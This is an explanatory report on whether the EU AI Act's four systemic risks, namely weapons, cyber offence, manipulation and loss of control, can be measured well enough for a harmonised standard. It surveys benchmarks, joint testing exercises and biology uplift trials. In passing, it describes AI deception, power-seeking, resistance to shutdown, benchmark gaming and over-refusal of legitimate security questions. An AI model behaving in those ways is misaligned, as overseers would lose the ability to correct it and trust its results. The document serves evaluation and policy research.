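# Which frontier AI risks can be measured well enough for a standard: biology, cyber, manipulation and loss of control

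## The four risks and the choice between a standard and guidance

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The European Union regulates them under the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), legislators amended the law in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028. Most of the Act covers AI systems for particular uses, such as recruitment or medical care. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on the companies behind the most capable ones, which must assess and reduce the large-scale risks their models create.

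The Commission has endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice that names four risks these companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Whether a European standard could prescribe how to assess these risks depends largely on how well they can be measured, and the usual view is that some can be measured much better than others.

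### Which models the rules cover, and what their providers must do

The Act calls these risks "systemic". The European Commission describes them as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces on its *Article 55* page, also requires the risk to be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale across the value chain.

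Under *Article 51*, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools that include benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). A provider, the company that places the model on the EU market, can contest the classification. It must then show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

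The 2026 amendments did not change the computing threshold, although it now looks low. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The number of providers that might use a standard is therefore likely to grow.

Article 55 sets these providers four duties. They must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (RGPD, *Article 55*). This includes adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harm. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, track, document and report serious incidents, and ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose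 AI models*, 2024). The first duty relies on standardised protocols, but no harmonised European standard provides any for these models.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice or a harmonised standard. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess (activemind.legal, *Article 55*).

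### Four definitions and one procedure

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), and its final text dates from July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code defines the four risks briefly, and the wording of the definitions matters for measuring them.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks are the risks that a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. A model contributes to these risks if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they can achieve. This applies at every stage, from designing, developing and acquiring a weapon to releasing, distributing and using it.

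Cyber offence is the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. The same two conditions apply: lower barriers or greater impact. The experts' examples are automatically discovering vulnerabilities, generating exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), operational use and scaling attacks.

Harmful manipulation means enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It targets large populations or decision-makers in high-stakes positions. The definition emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people do not notice or cannot reasonably detect. It includes damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights as a possible result.

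Loss of control is the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The experts list possible origins, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI systems.

For biology and cyber, a tester can in principle compare what an attacker achieves with the model and without it. Manipulation also involves someone who uses the model, but the harm is what other people come to believe or do. Loss of control may involve no malicious user. This risk depends partly on the model's capabilities (what it can do when made to try) and partly on its propensities (what it tends to do when it has a choice).

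The Code nevertheless prescribes the same steps for all four risks. A signatory identifies the risk and develops scenarios of how it could come about. It then analyses the risk by gathering information from outside the model (literature, incident data, expert interviews), testing the AI model, modelling how the harm would unfold, and estimating its probability and severity. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If it is not, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may proceed only once the risk is acceptable. Monitoring continues after release.

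This common procedure leaves considerable room for judgement. Signatories can express their estimate of risk as a number or a word such as "moderate". They can test models with question sets, practical tasks, expert attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, studies of how much a model helps people, simulations and other methods. They must ensure internal validity, external validity (whether a result holds outside the test) and reproducibility, but the Code does not prescribe a particular test for any of the risks.

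Signatories have less room in how they define risk tiers. For each risk, they must define tiers that rest on the model's capabilities and "are measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Code allows other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four specified risks. A signatory that finds manipulation hard to measure must still define measurable tiers for it. The Code thus already assumes that all four risks can be measured in some way, but it leaves each company to decide what to measure and where to set the tiers.

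### What a standard would add

A harmonised standard turns the requirements of an EU law into technical specifications that a company can follow. The European Commission starts the process by formally asking the recognised European standardisation organisations to write one. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation. In 2021 they set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, where experts from industry, academia and wider society draft the texts. Commission officials attend some of the meetings but do not write the standards. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

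That reference gives the standard its legal force. A provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that it meets its duties to the extent that the standard covers them. The authorities then bear the burden of proving otherwise.

Adherence to the Code has a weaker effect. It helps a provider demonstrate compliance, but the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence, and the Commission says that only harmonised standards confer the presumption. A provider that follows guidance, meaning any text that advises on compliance without conferring the presumption, still has to make its own case that it complies.

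The quality of a test matters more in a standard than in guidance. If a test recommended in guidance turns out to be poor, the Commission can disregard a good result and ask for better evidence. If a harmonised standard contains the same test, a provider that passes it is presumed to comply with the law, and the Commission has to prove that the result means little. But without a standard to follow, even a provider that tests carefully cannot be sure in advance that its evidence will satisfy the Commission.

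JTC 21 is not at present writing a standard for general-purpose models under the Commission's request. That request covers ten areas:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

All ten items in the European Commission's 2025 request support the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses. The request's recitals on free movement and competition also refer to high-risk systems throughout. Even the cybersecurity item covers the security of AI systems, not the help a model could give an attacker.

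This work has taken longer than planned. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. CEN-CENELEC adopted one standard, on quality management, in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system*. The process has also been criticised as not open enough, and on 27 November the European Ombudsman called for more transparency in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

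No request for standards on general-purpose models had become public by early December 2026. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission wanted to test the Code in practice first, and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. The Commission's priorities for 2026, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) summarised them from press reports, did not include such a request either. The scope of a future standard is therefore still open, and covering only some of the risks would not disrupt any drafting under way.

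### Where the ranking of the four risks comes from

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) supports the view that the four risks differ in maturity. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, surveys the available safety benchmarks and briefly assesses each risk. These benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks or questions that let testers compare models.

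| Risk | Verdict of Vanschoren | Tests and frameworks named |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | "a quite mature field" | CyberSecEval, a set of evaluations from Meta's Purple Llama project |
| CBRN | several efforts under way | RAND's work on benchmarks of biological knowledge; Anthropic's AI Safety Level framework |
| Harmful manipulation | early stages | MakeMePay, OpenDeception, TruthfulQA, ToxiGen, ForbiddenQuestions, VLDBench |
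| Loss of control | early stages | The time horizon metric of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models |

The entries differ in kind as well as number. CyberSecEval builds on two security industry references, the CWE list of software weaknesses and the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques. Cyber benchmarks cover offensive skills, autonomous operations and spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to one victim). They also cover a model's susceptibility to prompt injection, where hidden instructions hijack it. For CBRN, Vanschoren names one body of work on testing and one company framework, which sets out safeguards but is not a test.

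In MakeMePay, one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money. OpenDeception simulates telecommunications fraud, product promotion and emotional deception. The other four tests in that row cover related problems, such as hate speech, disinformation and the repetition of human falsehoods. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can complete on its own with 50% reliability, measured by how long a skilled human would need. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but it doesn't measure whether people could still stop the agents.

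Vanschoren also describes three general tools: Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute; AI Luminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons; and the LM Eval Harness, from the research group EleutherAI. AI Luminate covers twelve hazards, including CBRN. Even with these tools, the field still has what Vanschoren calls a "lack of common standards and open frameworks".

The ranking has limited authority. The Joint Research Centre published the work as an external study, and neither its editors nor the Commission adopt its conclusions. Vanschoren worked from the third draft of the Code, which, according to the study, defined harmful manipulation as a targeted distortion of behaviour that causes significant harm on a large scale. The final text also covers beliefs, so a change of opinion may now count even if nobody acts on it. The verdicts take up little more than a page, and Vanschoren gives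 no criteria for calling one field mature and another young.

Vanschoren's study also had a different purpose, which was to find out whether safety benchmarks could help the Commission decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class. A test good enough to raise a warning about a model may be too weak to support a legal presumption that its provider has done enough.

Vanschoren would still test for the less mature risks. The study proposes a cheap first round of screening for every general-purpose model, including new techniques for detecting manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, raised a warning or served high-risk uses would go on to a second round of more expensive tests for risks such as CBRN and cyber offence. Vanschoren adds that the authorities should probably review safety benchmarks every six months. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal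 aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported in October that European standards take six years on average, which the Commission hopes to cut to four. Even a mature set of tests could therefore be out of date before a standard that named them was finished.

The Commission could wait until it can request a standard for all four risks together, or it could request one now for cyber offence and CBRN and leave manipulation and loss of control to the Code and to guidance. Article 55 would oblige providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks in either case, but the choice would determine for which risks they could rely on a presumption of conformity and for which they would have to argue for their own methods. The decision depends on which of the four risks, if any, can already be measured well enough to justify that presumption.

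## What a measurement must do before a standard can require it

How good a measurement must be depends on what the standard requires providers to do with it. A standard can require a process (assess this risk and record how), a method (run this kind of test in this way) or a threshold (act if the result passes this level), and each needs more scientific support than the one before.

### Process, method and threshold

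A process requirement leaves the choice of tests to the provider. For example, ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, sets out stages for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks in any organisation without specifying the tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI-specific process standards mostly address systems built for narrow tasks. European drafters therefore could not simply copy them. A process standard does not depend on any particular test, but experts must agree on what the risk is and understand how the harm could come about well enough to notice when an assessment has left out something important.

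A method requirement prescribes the test instead of letting each provider choose one. For cyber offence, it might require every provider to test its model on a set of hacking tasks with specified tools, a minimum number of attempts and a minimum amount of computing. Anyone who writes this into a standard is vouching for the test, so the tasks must reflect the risk, and two competent laboratories that follow the text must get much the same result.

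Under a threshold requirement, a provider must take a step such as adding safeguards or holding back the model when the model's result reaches a set level. The drafters need a reason for choosing that level. If it is too high, the provider of a dangerous model gets the presumption of conformity, and if it is too low, providers of harmless models pay for unnecessary safeguards.

The Code of Practice's common procedure is a process requirement, and a standard could adopt it with little new science. Test quality becomes decisive only if the standard also sets methods or thresholds. For some risks, a standard may be able to require a process long before it can set a threshold.

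### Capability, propensity, uplift and harm

Evaluations named for the same risk often measure different things. In cyber offence, a capability test shows whether a model can break into a computer when testers instruct it to and give it the tools. A propensity test shows whether the model complies when a user asks it to do so, or does so unprompted. An uplift study measures how much better people with the model do than people with only the tools they already had. Harm is what happens in the world, such as how many hospitals lose access to their records in a year and what that costs.

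Most evaluations measure capability or propensity, while the law concerns harm. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A benchmark can show that a capability exists, but not how likely or how severe the harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues likewise warn that capability assessments "alone cannot express risk".

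The missing pieces become visible once the risk is written out. In a method by Murray and others that Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts break an attack into steps and estimate roughly the following:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability that every step succeeds × damage per successful attack

Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers have a 50% chance of completing each one. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises the chance for one step to 90%, the attack succeeds about 5.6% of the time, so expected harm nearly doubles. If the model also makes the attack easy enough for ten times as many people to try it, expected harm rises to eighteen times the original level. A capability test provides evidence about one step. It does not measure how many people will try, how well the targets defend themselves or how much harm a successful attack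 would do.

A test score also does not translate directly into a probability for the step it measures. Analysts ask experts to convert the score. Most current risk models also treat the steps as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Uplift studies come closer to the quantity of interest because they observe people. But as attackers adopt AI for routine work, it becomes harder to use real incidents to compare AI-assisted attackers with unaided ones. Researchers may eventually have to recruit participants to establish any baseline.

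Despite this criticism, a standard can have providers run capability tests as warning signs, even if nobody knows the probability of harm, much as Vanschoren proposed for screening. But the criticism does undermine a threshold based only on a score, with no account of how the measured capability would lead to harm.

### Seven conditions

The checklist below turns these demands into seven conditions. Most of them answer weaknesses that Jackson, Ziosi and their colleagues find in current evaluations.

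| Condition | Question to ask | Needed from |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Do experts agree on what the risk is and what counts as a bad result? | Process |
| Threat model | Does a step-by-step account link the result to harm? | Process |
| Construct validity | Does the test measure the thing it is named after? | Method |
| External validity | Does the result hold outside the test? | Method |
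| Reproducibility | Do different laboratories get the same result? | Method |
| Defensible threshold | Is there a reason to act at this level and not another? | Threshold |
| Resistance to saturation and gaming | Will the test still tell models apart, and can a provider improve its score without reducing the risk? | Method |

Testers who disagree over definitions can reach different results from the same behavior. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on government institutes that tested whether AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) leak sensitive information. Suppose an agent, when asked, sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The agent passes if the testers regard the request as benign and fails if they regard it as harmful.

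A test can also have a clear definition but no threat model. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark in which a model names role models from a given country and scores lower if the list leans towards figures from autocratic regimes. The dashboard counts this benchmark under harmful manipulation. A slanted list may well be undesirable, but the score doesn't show who would use such a list, on whom, or how it would distort the behaviour of a large population.

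A benchmark lacks construct validity when its questions measure less than its label implies. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, found 813 benchmark questions that relate to misalignment with human intent. Most came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer every question correctly and still act against its users' wishes.

The same dashboard provides a direct comparison for judging external validity. Emmerson and colleagues gave models requests as published, then embedded the same requests in a simulated workplace with instructions, documents and earlier messages. On a scale where 100 is safest, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72 to 52, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 86 to 91. The published requests alone would have made DeepSeek look safer than it was in the simulated workplace and Claude less safe, and even the simulation only approximates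 real use.

Laboratories can get different results even on a simple reading test. In a 2024 pilot, the US AI Safety Institute scored a model at 82.7 out of 100 on a set of reading-comprehension questions, while its British counterpart scored the same model at 73.3. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* attributes the gap to how the two teams worded their instructions and whether they had the model reason step by step.

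Thresholds tend to be either vague or hard to connect to test results. Some companies promise to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, but Jackson and colleagues find that phrase too imprecise to enforce consistently. California's law on frontier AI is more exact. It covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but no benchmark score corresponds to that amount of harm. A defensible threshold would need a number that laboratories can measure and an argument that connects that number to a level of harm.

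The last condition is that a measurement must still work once companies know the test. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training included data from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, as Prandi and colleagues note, so a high score there might partly reflect memory. A safety test can be gamed more crudely. A model that refuses to write any code would look perfectly safe on a benchmark of requests for help with cyber-attacks, so Emmerson and colleagues also show how often models refuse legitimate security questions. A legal presumption would give providers a stronger reason to game a test than any leaderboard does.

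### Why the number of tests is a poor guide

The number of tests in a field is a poor guide to its maturity. In August 2025, Prandi and colleagues published the first large count of how benchmark questions relate to the Code's risks. They reported that 88.2% of the questions bore on harmful manipulation, 1.7% on CBRN, 0.8% on cyber offence and 0.4% on loss of control. Ranking the fields by these shares would put manipulation, supposedly one of the two least mature, far ahead of the others. Only loss of control would keep its place in the usual ranking.

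The researchers began by checking which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used, according to the companies' public documentation. They chose five of these and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested, from a list of 22 based on the Code. Three language models then labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers used that model to label the full set.

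The labelling seems sound enough for a rough count. The next step is the problem. The Code doesn't list which labels belong to which risk, so the team decided by hand.

| Risk | Reported share | Largest contributors | Questions on the abilities at the centre of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | False statements (104,640) and bias (56,249) | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
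| CBRN | 1.7% | Tendency to use abilities harmfully (1,857) | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

Questions about false statements and bias make up about 94% of the manipulation total. Most of the questions about false statements come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions. Any wrong answer there can count as a hallucination, but getting a chemistry question wrong is not manipulation. Bias is more relevant because prejudiced answers could influence people, but the Code's definition requires a strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs. Only 642 questions, about a third of one per cent of the whole set, test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

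The totals also count some questions more than once, because a question could carry several labels and some labels count towards two totals. The 1,353 questions on lawlessness count towards both CBRN and cyber offence, and the 813 on misalignment count towards both manipulation and loss of control.

The low figures for biology and cyber also depend on which benchmarks were selected. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding benchmarks because they judged them to have little direct relevance to safety. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio, a specialised biology benchmark, but it was not among the final six. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential evaluations. The study supports only the conclusion that the general benchmarks companies most often publicise contain almost nothing about the abilities that make any of the four risks dangerous,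 so it cannot be used to rank the four fields by maturity.

A year later, Emmerson and colleagues chose public benchmarks specifically for the four risks. Their Systemic Risk Index draws 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks and applies them to 18 models. Even so, 11 of the dashboard's 20 rows of results concern manipulation, compared with five for cyber offence, three for CBRN and one for loss of control. Three of the cyber and CBRN rows do not affect the score.

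The content of these rows matters more than their number. The manipulation rows include measures of the model's approval of political leaders, its agreement with authoritarian statements, and its willingness to give revisionist accounts of history. Others are closer to manipulation, such as one that records whether a model agrees to persuade someone towards an unethical goal, but none measures whether a person changed their mind. Under cyber offence, one benchmark gives the model criminal tasks but no tools to carry them out, so it tests willingness, not ability. The single row for loss of control consists of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival, and its answers may differ from what it does.

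The pipeline improves on a plain count in one respect, by testing how much each result depends on the form of the question. For each item, the team used another model to reword the request and to build the workplace scenarios described above. They excluded the original wording from the scores, in case the models had seen it in training. They then calculated both an average and a worst case, which takes each model's lowest score on each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 72, but their worst cases were 50 and 36. With a threshold of 40, both models would pass on the average, but Llama would fail on the worst case, so a standard would have to prescribe the scoring rule as well as the threshold.

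Rewording also changed what the test items measured more for some risks than for others. A human rater, who did not know how the items had been produced, compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The share was 96% for loss of control, 92% for cyber offence, 79% for CBRN and 67% for manipulation. When the change was a simple paraphrase, only half of the manipulation items still tested the same harm. Each figure for one type of change within one risk rests on eight pairs, so these numbers are only suggestive. But they fit the suspicion that whether a message is manipulative depends heavily on its exact wording and context, which would make it hard to refresh a manipulation test without changing what it measures.

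Emmerson and colleagues do not offer the index as a certificate of safety or compliance, but their survey of 21 users suggests that people could easily mistake it for one. Although 20 said they understood what the score represented, only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### What government institutes found when they tested together

The best public evidence on reproducibility comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), in which government bodies compare how they test models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint exercises as of November 2026.

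In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks. On GSM8K, Singapore first obtained 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number in different ways. Once corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

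The reading-comprehension gap in the same pilot arose because the Americans had put more effort into getting good answers out of the model, not because anyone had made a mistake. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes results reproducibility, where repeating a method gives statistically similar values, from inferential reproducibility, where different set-ups lead to similar conclusions. A detailed standard can secure results reproducibility by fixing the length limits, scoring and prompts. But a fixed prompt may suit one model better than another, and then every laboratory would report the same underestimate for the model it suits less. For dangerous capabilities, testers want to know the best that a model can do, which depends on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing budget they use to draw it out. A method requirement would therefore have to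 set a minimum level of elicitation and allow testers to exceed it, which would make results somewhat less comparable.

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, on whether results change with the language of the test. The network's third exercise was on agents. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, gave two open models security puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode. They started from a common set-up with ten attempts per task, then changed one setting at a time.

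Several settings mattered less than Seah and colleagues had expected. They found no statistically significant effect from rewording the instructions or removing a single tool. Doubling the computing budget produced almost no additional successes. Making the answers more random worsened the results of one of the two models but had little effect on the other. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. The stronger model solved about two-thirds of the InterCode tasks but only about a tenth of those in Cybench. A success-rate threshold is therefore meaningless unless the standard also fixes the tasks.

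The exercise also uncovered faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or blocked internet access, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task told the agent to open a file that did not exist under that name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable models might have found a way round these obstacles, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do. Researchers can correct such an error in an afternoon, but if the faulty task were part of a harmonised standard, the correction might have to wait for a revision.

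The institutes tested only two models, the margins of error were wide, and each institute varied different settings. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how much the set-up affects a score than of whether three laboratories working separately would get the same score. A joint project between the Singapore AISI and its Korean counterpart addresses the second question more directly. The two institutes agreed on the main features of the agents and on the scoring criteria, but built their test environments independently to see whether this affected the findings (Singapore AISI, 2026). Providers working from the same European standard would be in a similar position.

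Scoring was harder when a task had no single correct answer. In the part of the third exercise on fraud and leaked information, two language models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked their verdicts. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and were more lenient than the people for most languages. The judges on Emmerson's dashboard did better, agreeing with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This may be because they mostly assessed written replies, while the institutes' judges had to follow long sequences of actions. Drafters of a standard would therefore need to validate an automated judge for each kind of test, because one that works for chat may not work for agents.

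Reproducibility also matters to the authority that has to challenge a provider's result. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office ran the cyber evaluations itself, but Adan and colleagues class its role as "execution without design", meaning that others had designed the tests. That experience would help the AI Office repeat a test that a standard prescribes. But to rebut the presumption of conformity, it might have to show that the prescribed test had missed something, and for that it would need to design a better one.

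## Biological and other weapons risks: from knowledge tests to laboratory trials

Biological weapons have the most developed tests of the four kinds of weapon in the Code's CBRN category. These tests progress from written questions to multi-step tasks for AI agents, then to exercises in which people work with a model's help, and finally to trials in a real laboratory. Each method comes closer than the last to what an attacker would have to do, and generally takes more time and organisation.

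### Questions that most virologists get wrong

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built the best-known question set, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 279 questions concern practical problems in a virology laboratory, and 172 of them require interpreting images. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test covers methods and troubleshooting that could serve both research and misuse, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A companion set, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons.

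For each question, a model sees between four and ten statements and must identify every correct one, so a random guess succeeds at best about one time in 16. Virologists averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to consult anything except a language model or a colleague. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of them on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) that Anthropic published in September 2026.

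This human baseline was useful while models scored below it, because a developer could argue that a model with less practical knowledge than a virologist would add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Models no longer fall short of the baseline, so that argument no longer works, and nobody knows how much more dangerous a model that scores 58% is than one that scores 45%.

Small differences in score may not reflect real differences between models. When Anthropic updated its software for the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful, but Opus 5 would have exceeded a legal threshold of 57% only with the old software, and Mythos 5 only with the new.

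METR estimates that the virology test cost $0.4 million to create, and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology research questions, cost $2.9 million. Running the questions on each new model then costs very little, which makes this the easiest method to write into a standard. However, the tests don't measure whether a user could get and apply the same answers. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the details that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, notice a wrong answer, or have the skill to carry out a right one.

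### Longer tasks for AI agents

An attacker would need help with a long project, so testers also give models extended assignments and let them plan, search and use software. Two of Anthropic's tasks test whether a model can design a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87.

Another task tests whether a model can design DNA orders that would pass DNA manufacturers' safety checks. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to stop using this test because the automatic grading may reject designs that would work and accept others that would not. If a standard had required the test, every provider would now have to run it even though its main user has lost confidence in it.

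Two more tasks, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, require models to predict or design the properties of biological sequences. These skills matter for gene therapy, but could also help someone develop a new weapon. The data are unpublished, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. One task also has a strong human comparison, because 57 specialists have attempted it since 2018. Mythos 5.1 scored above their 90th percentile at prediction. It improved on every measure when Anthropic raised its time limit from two hours to 24 and let it study eight earlier attempts. The shorter run therefore understated what the model could do, which is another example of the elicitation problem.

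These tasks need hours of computing per attempt, but building them probably takes more effort, because it requires specialists, private data and people to compare the models with. The tasks show what a model can do alone at a computer, whereas the usual concern is a person who uses the model and then has to work with real materials.

### People with and without a model

An uplift trial tests people working with a model. In an early example, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported such a trial by July 2025.

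Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a later trial of 33 participants with doctoral-level expertise in biology. Those with a model earned an average of 64% of the available marks on a catastrophic scenario, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on eight sets of computer-based problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without models. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with models were about four times as accurate overall as those without. On three of the four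 sets that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were getting less from the models than they could have. Participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found questions from two public sets online, but neither weakness could easily explain a fourfold difference.

Developers have since moved towards exercises in which every participant has a model. For Mythos 5.1, teams of a biologist and an expert in language models had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from those of plant disease specialists. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026,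 *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 did.

Those figures are opinions about a comparison that nobody ran. Without a control group, an exercise can show how good the plans are, but not how much the model contributed to them. According to the same card, graders have never given a plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A standard that called for "uplift trials" without requiring a control group would let providers run the cheaper exercise instead of the more informative controlled trial.

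### Trials in a real laboratory

Laboratory work takes practical skills that written tests don't measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done such work attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. The published figures for the control group after a second attempt are inconsistent, and staff helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot mainly shows that such a trial is feasible.

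The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, into two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

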